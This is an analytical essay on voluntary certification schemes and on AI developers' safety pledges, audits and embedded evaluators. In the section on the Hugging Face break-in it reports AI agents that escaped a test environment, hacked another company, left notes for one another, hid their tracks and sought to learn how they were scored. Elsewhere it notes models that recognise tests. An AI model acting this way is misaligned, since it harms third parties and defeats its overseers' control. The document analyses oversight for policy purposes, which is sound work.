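Neither of these studies shows that buyers can tell a strict label from a lax one when the two compete. The refrigerator shoppers had only one voluntary label of this kind to consider, and eBay changed its only seller badge for everyone at once. The confusion over the European Union's flower label and the long success of TRUSTe's seal suggest that many buyers can't tell the difference. Ordinary shoppers probably respond mostly to whether a label is there. A company that buys the same part every month has more reason to read the rules and can ask to see the audit.

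Investors also have a strong reason to pay attention. In an earlier article, *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* (2013), Foster and Gutierrez studied a sample of publicly traded firms in the Mexican programme and found that share prices rose unusually when the firms announced a certificate.

The rise suggests that investors learned good news from the certificate, but the news may have been about the plant's legal risk rather than its pollution. A certified plant could tell its bank that it would not suddenly face a large fine after a failed inspection, partly because it would have no routine inspections for two years. Investors would value that exemption even if they didn't care about the plant's emissions or suspected the auditor had been too generous. A higher share price is therefore evidence that a badge is worth money to its holder, but not that the holder is safe.

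### A reputation that rivals share

When outsiders can't tell firms apart, an accident at one firm hurts the others. Customers may avoid the whole industry, and legislators may write new rules for all of it. The firms therefore share a reputation, and each has a reason to leave the work of protecting it to the others.

Suppose one firm in an industry of 100 similar firms could spend 10 on safety and improve the industry's reputation by an amount worth 30 in total. The spending is worthwhile for the industry, but the firm's own share of the gain is only 0.3, so it will not spend the 10 unless it also saves money by having fewer accidents. A trade association can try to solve this problem by making every member meet a standard. But if the association doesn't check compliance, each member can avoid spending the 10 and still benefit from the standard's good name.

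Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this kind of spillover in the American chemical industry by looking at how one company's accident affected other companies' share prices. The damage to other companies grew after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 and shrank after the industry created Responsible Care. Accidents at member companies also did less harm to the rest of the industry than they otherwise would have, which suggests that the programme helped protect the reputation members shared with non-members.

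Responsible Care seems to have reassured investors when it had no outside audits and its members were not cutting their pollution any faster than other firms. Investors may have mistakenly treated membership as evidence of care that members were not taking. Alternatively, they may have cared about accidents, which the programme may have reduced, rather than routine pollution. They may also have thought the programme made harsh new laws less likely, in which case they could have been right about share prices without believing that any plant was safer.

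Memories of Bhopal were also fading in the 1990s, so accidents might have done less damage to other companies even without the programme. Fading memories less easily explain why members' accidents in particular did less damage, but members also differed from other firms in size and type of business.

A shared reputation also affects whether rivals will expose each other. Makers of refrigerators complained about LG's energy tests because a customer who lost faith in LG would probably buy from one of them. But a chemical company that exposes a dangerous competitor may frighten its own neighbours and attract inspectors to its own plants, so it might prefer to raise the matter privately or say nothing. Rivals are therefore useful for exposing problems where buyers can switch from one named firm to another, but much less useful where a scandal would hurt them all, as tends to be the case when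 a badge covers a whole industry.

### When a second label lowers the standard

Firms that find a label too demanding can create their own. Industry associations have often done this after an environmental group launched a strict label, and their versions usually have weaker rules. A second label may attract firms that would never have joined the first, so it does not necessarily make things worse.

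Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, modelled competition between a label from an environmental group and one from industry. They assumed that every labelled product met its label's standard. Even then, the environment could end up worse off with both labels than with the environmental group's label alone.

For example, suppose 40 of an industry's 100 plants hold a strict label that requires each to cut its emissions by 10 tons, for a total of 400 tons. The industry then introduces an easier label that requires a cut of 4 tons, and 30 unlabeled plants adopt it, which cuts another 120 tons. But each plant that switches from the strict label to the easier one cuts 6 tons less.

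| Plants that switch from the strict label | Total cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| None | 520 tons |
| 10 | 460 tons |
| 20 | 400 tons, the same as with one label |
| 25 | 370 tons |
| All 40 | 280 tons |

In general, the second label helps if

new joiners × easier standard > switchers × difference between the two standards.

The number of switchers depends largely on whether customers can tell the labels apart. If customers pay the same for either, no plant has a commercial reason to keep the strict label, and all 40 switch. If they pay clearly more for the strict one, most of its holders will stay, and the easier label will mainly attract plants that were doing nothing. The risk of switching is greatest for goods sold in shops, because ordinary shoppers seem poor at ranking labels. The Groucho effect makes the problem worse when many labels are in use, because each additional easy label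 gives buyers another reason to doubt all of them.

The calculation holds both standards fixed, but the organisers can change them. An environmental group that is losing members may relax its rules to win them back, or it may give up on the less committed firms and make its label stricter. An industry association may have to raise its standard if critics can show an important customer how weak that standard is.

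In forestry, campaigners who preferred the Forest Stewardship Council's label to the industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative pressed large retailers to act. In 1999 Home Depot, then the largest seller of timber in the United States, announced that it would favour certified wood. The industry's scheme moved towards outside audits during the same period. A retailer of that size had the resources to compare the two labels' rules, and timber companies could not easily ignore its conclusion. But the council also wanted more certified wood to reach the shops, and it began to allow its label on some products made only partly from certified wood.

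## What the record of AI developers' safety pledges shows

Since 2023, governments have persuaded AI companies to sign pledges to develop their most powerful models safely. Signing one works much like joining a voluntary programme. The company gets public credit, and outsiders may take its signature as a sign that it is more careful than its rivals.

### Six schemes compared

The table covers the four main pledges to governments, the industry's own association and the European Union's code of practice.

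| Scheme | Who could join | Who joined | What they promised | Who checks | Can a member lose its place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies that the US government approached | 16 companies between July 2023 and July 2024 | To test models before release, protect them from theft and report on their abilities and risks | Nobody | No procedure |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that the British and South Korean governments approached | 16 at the summit, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | To publish a safety framework and set their own limits for severe risks | The companies themselves | No procedure |
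| Frontier Model Forum, founded July 2023 | Frontier AI developers that the Forum accepts | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the end of 2024 | To share safety research and information about risks | No outside body | The Forum controls its own membership |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice, July 2025 | Any provider of general-purpose models | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others by August 2025; xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused | To document models, respect copyright and, for the most powerful models, control severe risks | The European Commission | Fines are possible under the AI Act, for signatories and non-signatories alike |
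| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Companies whose leaders attended a White House lunch | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor of each company's choice | No procedure |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Any government, company or group that endorses it | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and six or seven smaller companies | To disclose abilities and risks, support some outside testing and be able to shut models down | Not settled | No procedure |

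Unlike the others, the European code is tied to a law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and following the code is one way to show they meet those duties. A company that refuses to sign still has to comply by some other means.

No company had to pass a test before signing any of the four pledges to governments. There is no admission rate to study, because governments mostly chose whom to approach and there is no sign that they turned anyone away. In terms of the separating condition, signing requires almost nothing of a developer, and the chance and size of a penalty are both close to zero, so safe and unsafe developers have similar reasons to sign.

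A pledge's wording can also leave a signatory with little to do. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the first seven companies to sign in 2023. Their promises covered models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never caught up with the leaders would have had no obligations under them. When eight more companies joined that September, the government changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's best one.

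The 2026 accord is a single page, and its main architect was Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch with President Trump and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Zuckerberg called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to". A standard that every company can accept is unlikely to show which of them is safest. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to National Law Review it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency. It also does not define who counts as an independent auditor or require companies to publish the audits.

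The Paris Call is longer but no firmer. Its signatories as a group commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but the paragraph on developers commits them to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that lets nobody test its models could argue that continuing to refuse is consistent with its existing practices.

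It is not certain who signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, names nine governments and nine companies, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which explains the extra governments but not the missing company. The wording also differs slightly, as only the Dutch text includes verification among the matters that need urgent results.

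### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of whether signatories had kept one of these pledges. The researchers divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's wording. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024, and did not count leaks or news reports.

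A company earned a point only if the researchers found company documents showing that it had done what the indicator described. Companies earned 53% of the points on average, but average scores varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
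| Research risks to society, including privacy and harm to children | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Keep model weights secure | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The top score is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and received all four points for having nothing to mark. A company could earn 13% of the total this way, as much as Apple earned altogether.

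Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model and strip out its safeguards. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The figures differ only because Palantir has no points for this commitment in the text but full marks in the charts. Apart from Palantir, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points.

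A company with a low score here may still have protected its weights well and kept quiet about how, because a detailed description would help an attacker. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

The next table shows each company's total score, whether it was a member of the Forum at the end of 2024, and whether it signed each of the two 2026 pledges. Palantir and Scale AI have two scores because the text and charts give different figures.

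| Company | Score | Signed the 2023 commitments | Forum member | 2026 accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | July 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | 67% | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 | No | No | No |
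| Nvidia | 50% | September 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Salesforce | 50% | September 2023 | No | No | No |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 | No | No | Yes |
| Palantir | 37% or 47% | September 2023 | No | No | No |
| Scale AI | 37% or 40% | September 2023 | No | No | No |
| Adobe | 37% | September 2023 | No | No | No |
| Stability AI | 37% | September 2023 | No | No | No |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 | No | No | No |
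| Apple | 13% | July 2024 | No | No | No |

Small differences in this ranking, such as OpenAI's lead over Anthropic of one indicator out of 30, mean little. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions before the whole group settled the rest. Scoring at random, with points awarded at the same average rate, would have produced agreement about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague commitments. It is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to "advance privacy".

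The researchers also disagreed with some companies' own accounts. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The pledge was loose enough that each company could choose a reading it had already satisfied, so neither necessarily meant to mislead anyone.

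### Early signatories and Forum members

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The gap was larger between Forum members (74%) and other companies (41%). At first sight, these gaps suggest that a badge can identify the more responsible developers.

The two patterns largely overlap, because six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were the Forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. This suggests that signing early meant little by itself, although Inflection was not a typical company, since most of its staff had left for Microsoft in early 2024.

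Membership of the Forum also raised a company's score directly. One indicator was whether the company belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and the researchers awarded that point largely for being in the Forum. But that indicator is worth only about 3 percentage points, a tenth of the gap.

Company size may account for some of the rest. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can afford large safety and policy departments, which can publish more of the documents that earn points. But size in general is a poor explanation, because Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, while the much smaller OpenAI and Anthropic came first. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, but the September 2023 group had signed more than 15 months before it.

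A better explanation is the kind of business each company ran. The six Forum members were all building large general-purpose models, the subject of the commitments. Several of the others mainly sold software or services, and a company that trains few models of its own has little to report about protecting their weights. If this is right, Forum membership mostly shows that a company is a frontier AI developer, much as the Responsible Care logo mostly showed that its holder was a large chemical company.

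Signing one of the newer pledges is no better an indicator of a high score. The five signatories of the 2026 accord that Wang and colleagues had scored averaged 71%, while Microsoft and Amazon, which were represented at the lunch but did not sign, averaged 70%. The four scored signatories of the Paris Call also averaged 70%, while Google and Meta, which did not sign, averaged 72%. The scores were almost two years old by then, and the companies may have changed. Still, these results give an outsider no reason to think less of Google for not signing the Paris Call or of Microsoft for not signing the 2026 accord.

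Even a high score shows only that a company had published evidence of certain activities, not whether they worked. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also had no scores for companies that never signed and none from before the pledge, so it cannot show that signatories behaved better than other developers or that signing changed what they did.

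### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They left notes for one another and tried to cover their tracks, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

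By then OpenAI had signed the White House and Seoul commitments and the European code, and it was a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum. It also had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study. Someone who had used any of these to judge which developer was least likely to cause such an incident would have been wrong in this case.

It is less clear that OpenAI broke a promise. The White House commitment on red-teaming covers major public releases, and this incident happened during testing. A company could keep its promise to look for dangerous hacking abilities and cause a break-in while doing so. The Seoul commitments cover risks before release, but each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has crossed them. The 2026 pledges partly fill this gap. The accord covers training as well as deployment. It commits companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems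 "in unintended ways", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The Paris Call requires developers to be able to shut a model down during training and internal use.

OpenAI does not appear to have lost its place in any scheme because of the incident. It signed the accord two months later and the Paris Call four months later. The White House and Seoul commitments have no procedure for suspending a company, so nobody had to decide whether OpenAI should stay. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, by comparison, now suspend a site that reports a death.

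The break-in has instead led to a class action against OpenAI under a California computer crime law, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He also cites a New York Times report that months earlier the company had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity. If that report is accurate, OpenAI staff had useful information about the company's safety that the public could not have learned from a list of signatories.

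A single incident is still weak evidence about whether pledges work. Suppose a pledge is very effective and halves each developer's chance of a serious incident in a year, from 20% to 10%. With six signatories, the chance of at least one incident would still be 47%, compared with 74% if the pledge did nothing. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after learning of at least one incident, lower their estimate of the chance that the pledge works from 50% to 39%.

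According to CNA, Anthropic revealed the same month that its model Claude had broken into three companies' computers during tests, because a setup mistake had left it connected to the internet. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Meta also revealed a break-in by its models. Including OpenAI, half of the six companies that belonged to the Forum at the end of 2024 have now disclosed such incidents. This is much harder to put down to one company's bad luck, and it is a reason not to treat a signature as a sign that such incidents are rare.

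This does not show that signatories are more dangerous than other developers. Signatories include companies with some of the most capable models, which are better at breaking into systems, and they may test those models more. They also told the public what had happened, and a developer that had the same accident but didn't disclose it would look safer. As with toxic releases and injury logs, the record depends on what companies notice and report, and there is no comparable record for developers that signed no pledge.

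### The case for pledges

Supporters can reply that a pledge is meant to be a first step, so it is unfair to judge it as a finished safety system. Zuckerberg made this point when he called the accord "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considers it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered.

A public promise helps by giving outsiders something to compare with a company's conduct. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies because they had all signed the same list of commitments. Anthropic went further and published a page showing what it has done on each of its commitments, which the researchers recommend as a model for other developers. A promise may also create legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission took action against TRUSTe for deception after TRUSTe failed to carry out rechecks it had promised.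 It is doubtful that a vague pledge would support a similar case, and Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The Seoul commitments provide the best evidence that a pledge can change what companies publish. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. Anthropic and OpenAI had released frameworks in 2023, so the pledge did not prompt those. But three large companies are unlikely to have finished similar documents within days of the deadline by coincidence.

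A company can revise a safety framework that it wrote for itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Outside observers thought a revision had weakened several of its commitments, but no external body could demand a justification or impose a penalty. Rost rated six ways of governing AI on six criteria, and voluntary commitments by developers did worst, failing four, including accountability. The American system for approving medical devices that use AI failed none. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that he cannot tell whether voluntary commitments did badly because they are weak or because frontier models are especially hard to oversee.

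The second argument for pledges, that they lead to law, has some support. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which made the main Seoul promise a legal duty. The European code developed many of the same ideas under the AI Act. The 2026 accord could also become law, since it includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." According to National Law Review, the accord may matter more as a model for future regulation than for anything it requires now.

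Pledges can also take the place of law. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary promises reduced people's support for stricter rules, especially when a whole industry took part. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. Trump praised developers' "tremendous self-policing" about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. None of this proves that the accord has delayed a law, because Congress had failed to agree on one well before the accord.

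By contrast, the leaders of more than 20 other countries called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, even though most leading developers had been making voluntary promises for three years. The incidents of that summer seem to have outweighed any reassurance the promises gave.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris Call. But he argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because "it hasn't worked before." His claim is too sweeping if the aim is to get companies to publish frameworks, since several did so on time. But the public record so far contains very little evidence that such pledges prevent serious incidents.

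## What would make a badge for frontier AI developers credible

OSHA can judge a factory by comparing its injury rate with its industry's average, which usually covers many workplaces and injuries. Nobody can judge frontier AI developers this way, because there are only about six leading ones and the harm people fear most from them is a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

### Too few developers and too few disasters

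With six developers, "safer than average" means little. Suppose five each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the sixth has a 40% chance. The average is 15%, so five could truthfully claim to be safer than average, although a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe is far too high. A ranking would have the same weakness, because three of the six will always be in the safer half, however dangerous they are.

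A clean record also says little about rare disasters. Suppose six developers operate for three years, or 18 developer-years in total, without a catastrophe. If each has the same yearly risk r and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − r)^18. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only those risks that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

(1 − r)^18 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.15.

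The clean record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk as high as about 15% per developer. At that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the six in the following year would be 63%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, which is 50 years for six developers.

The record of a single developer is even less informative. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1% for a careful developer and 5% for a careless one. Their chances of getting through three years without a catastrophe are then 97% and 86%. Someone who initially put the chance that a developer was the careful one at 50% should raise it to 53% after three clean years.

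Smaller incidents are more common and could supply more data. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. But a badge awarded for having few incidents would favour developers that don't look for them.

Tests can produce large samples much faster. A tester might complete 1,000 runs in a few days, while six developers would need more than 160 years to build up 1,000 developer-years. If an agent behaves properly in all 1,000 runs, the same calculation puts its failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence. That still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million real tasks, and it assumes the agent behaves in real use as it did in the tests.

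A credible badge would have to be based on tests of the models and inspections of how the company works, including who can copy its model weights and who can stop a release.

### How a certificate drifts from practice

Inspection has its own problems. *AI Certification*, an early account of them for AI by Peter Cihon and three co-authors, describes two ways a certificate can fail to show what it is supposed to. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the holder does not follow the practices it is certified for, as with the 15 Performance Track members whose management systems turned out to be substandard. In "means-ends decoupling", the holder meets every requirement, but the requirements don't produce the intended result. This may have happened when Responsible Care introduced outside audits and its members' emissions did not measurably change.

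AI developers are especially prone to the first problem because outsiders cannot observe much of what matters. A customer can eventually notice that a chatbot is unreliable, but cannot tell whether its developer tested it thoroughly before release. Cihon and his co-authors recommend that assessors return regularly and gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. They also want failure to have serious consequences for the applicant, but warn that a burdensome assessment can drive away companies that would pass it.

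Their advice and the record of older schemes suggest five questions to ask about any proposed badge:

- Who may refuse it?
- Who pays the checker?
- What does the public learn about refusals?
- What does an incident trigger?
- What does a false claim cost?

If the answers are poor, the badge is unlikely to meet the separating condition, because an unsafe developer can expect to pass the check or to lose little by failing it.

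### How much an audit can rule out

An outside audit can range from a few days of typing questions into a chatbot to years of access to a company's computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that outsiders can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates come from the same paper, which describes them as very uncertain.

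| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Run their own tests for dangerous abilities and make limited attempts to defeat the safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
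| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of incidents and release decisions, staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, detailed computing records, internal messages about safety | Monitor systems continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
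| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus physical facilities and tamper-evident logs | Send several independent teams, inspect without warning, test hardware and reward whistleblowers | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might confirm that the company followed its own procedure before releasing a model. Both findings are useful, but many people would read a badge as "this developer is safe", which is a much broader claim.

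Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They were unsure when the top two levels would be feasible, but suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so have an interest in demand for audits, but they are candid about what the cheaper audits miss.

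They also argue that auditors should examine the whole company, not just its best-known product. A developer may protect its public chatbot well but put few restrictions on an internal model, or it may secure its website but guard its model weights poorly. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a testing environment, so an accurate audit of only the released products could have missed the danger.

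Audits of AI companies also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change a safety filter or give a model a new tool the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these conditions changes materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviews it. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

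The most serious objection is that the tests are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only when it expects a test, even 1,000 clean runs are weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

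Evaluators often have too little time as well. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio received four. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary.

These are good reasons to keep the claims on a badge narrow, but inspection can still be useful. An auditor can use existing methods to find out whether a company followed its release procedure, whether a former employee can still log in, or whether anyone was watching the agents during a test. Such checks could expose a careless developer, though they would not prove that a model is safe.

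### Certifying the management system

AI companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. CEPA, a policy think tank, reports that Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold this certification. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies conduct the audits, and a second standard, published in 2025, sets requirements for those bodies.

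ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a developer manages AI, roughly as ISO 14001 covers how a company manages pollution. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a process for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, but the certificate doesn't show that the developer decides well. CEPA notes, for example, that the certificate doesn't guarantee that people cannot misuse Anthropic's Claude. Some large companies have certified only parts of their AI operations, so a buyer should ask which parts the certificate covers.

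The certificate may still be worth having, though it is better at separating organised companies from chaotic ones than at separating leading developers from each other. ISO 14001 had encouraging results in Toffel's study of American factories, and a business buying AI software has good reason to prefer a supplier that keeps proper records. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all appear on CEPA's list, and all three have disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments.

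### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a developer can see much more than those who receive a finished model a few days before its release. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have access similar to that of employees, which NPR describes as the field's first embedded partnership. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff such access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

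The evaluators' rights to publish differ. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less freedom to publish. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published three months after a model's release is too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model on its first day.

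METR's earlier work suggests a partial remedy for redactions. METR (2026) reviewed the full text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Readers couldn't see the redacted passages, but they could learn whether an outsider thought the company had good reason to hide them. By contrast, companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) first received private reports and approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

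Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. An embedded evaluator can only report a problem, and the developer decides what to do about it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour, and that companies must also have a duty to fix the faults the testers find.

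Evaluators who depend on developers may also be reluctant to criticise them. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn of this kind of arrangement, citing Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

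The small number of developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to its independence, according to Brundage and colleagues. If an auditor worked for all six leading developers and no one else, and earned the same from each, every client would provide about 17% of its fees, which is above both limits.

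Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. If annual AAL-2 audits cost about $1 million each, even $10 million would cover several years of audits for one company. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum help start the fund but an independent non-profit run it.

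Philanthropists and other donors could also pay for assessments. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so an evaluator can evidently grow large without charging the companies it assesses.

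Under either kind of funding, auditors still depend on developers for access. METR acknowledges that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a law requiring outside evaluation would change this. Without such a law, auditors can at least follow a rule from financial auditing that Brundage and colleagues recommend. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion rather than leave the matter out.

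### A standards body run by the developers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test frontier models. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would fund the body, but most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

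The proposal led to talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to go ahead without it. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027 under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

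*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes an authority that would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but whose enforcement powers are not yet clear. The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokers under the oversight of a government commission. A broker generally needs to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so expulsion can end a broker's business. The new authority's enforcement powers matter because a developer that left a purely voluntary scheme could go on selling its models as before.

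Hassabis told Axios that being tested would itself be a "prestige kind of asset", because it would show that a developer mattered. That could attract members, but the badge would then signal a company's importance rather than its safety, as membership of the Frontier Model Forum already does.

A body that three leading companies design could also hurt their competitors. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to take part in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worried that the body would become a barrier to entry. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look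 like "moat digging".

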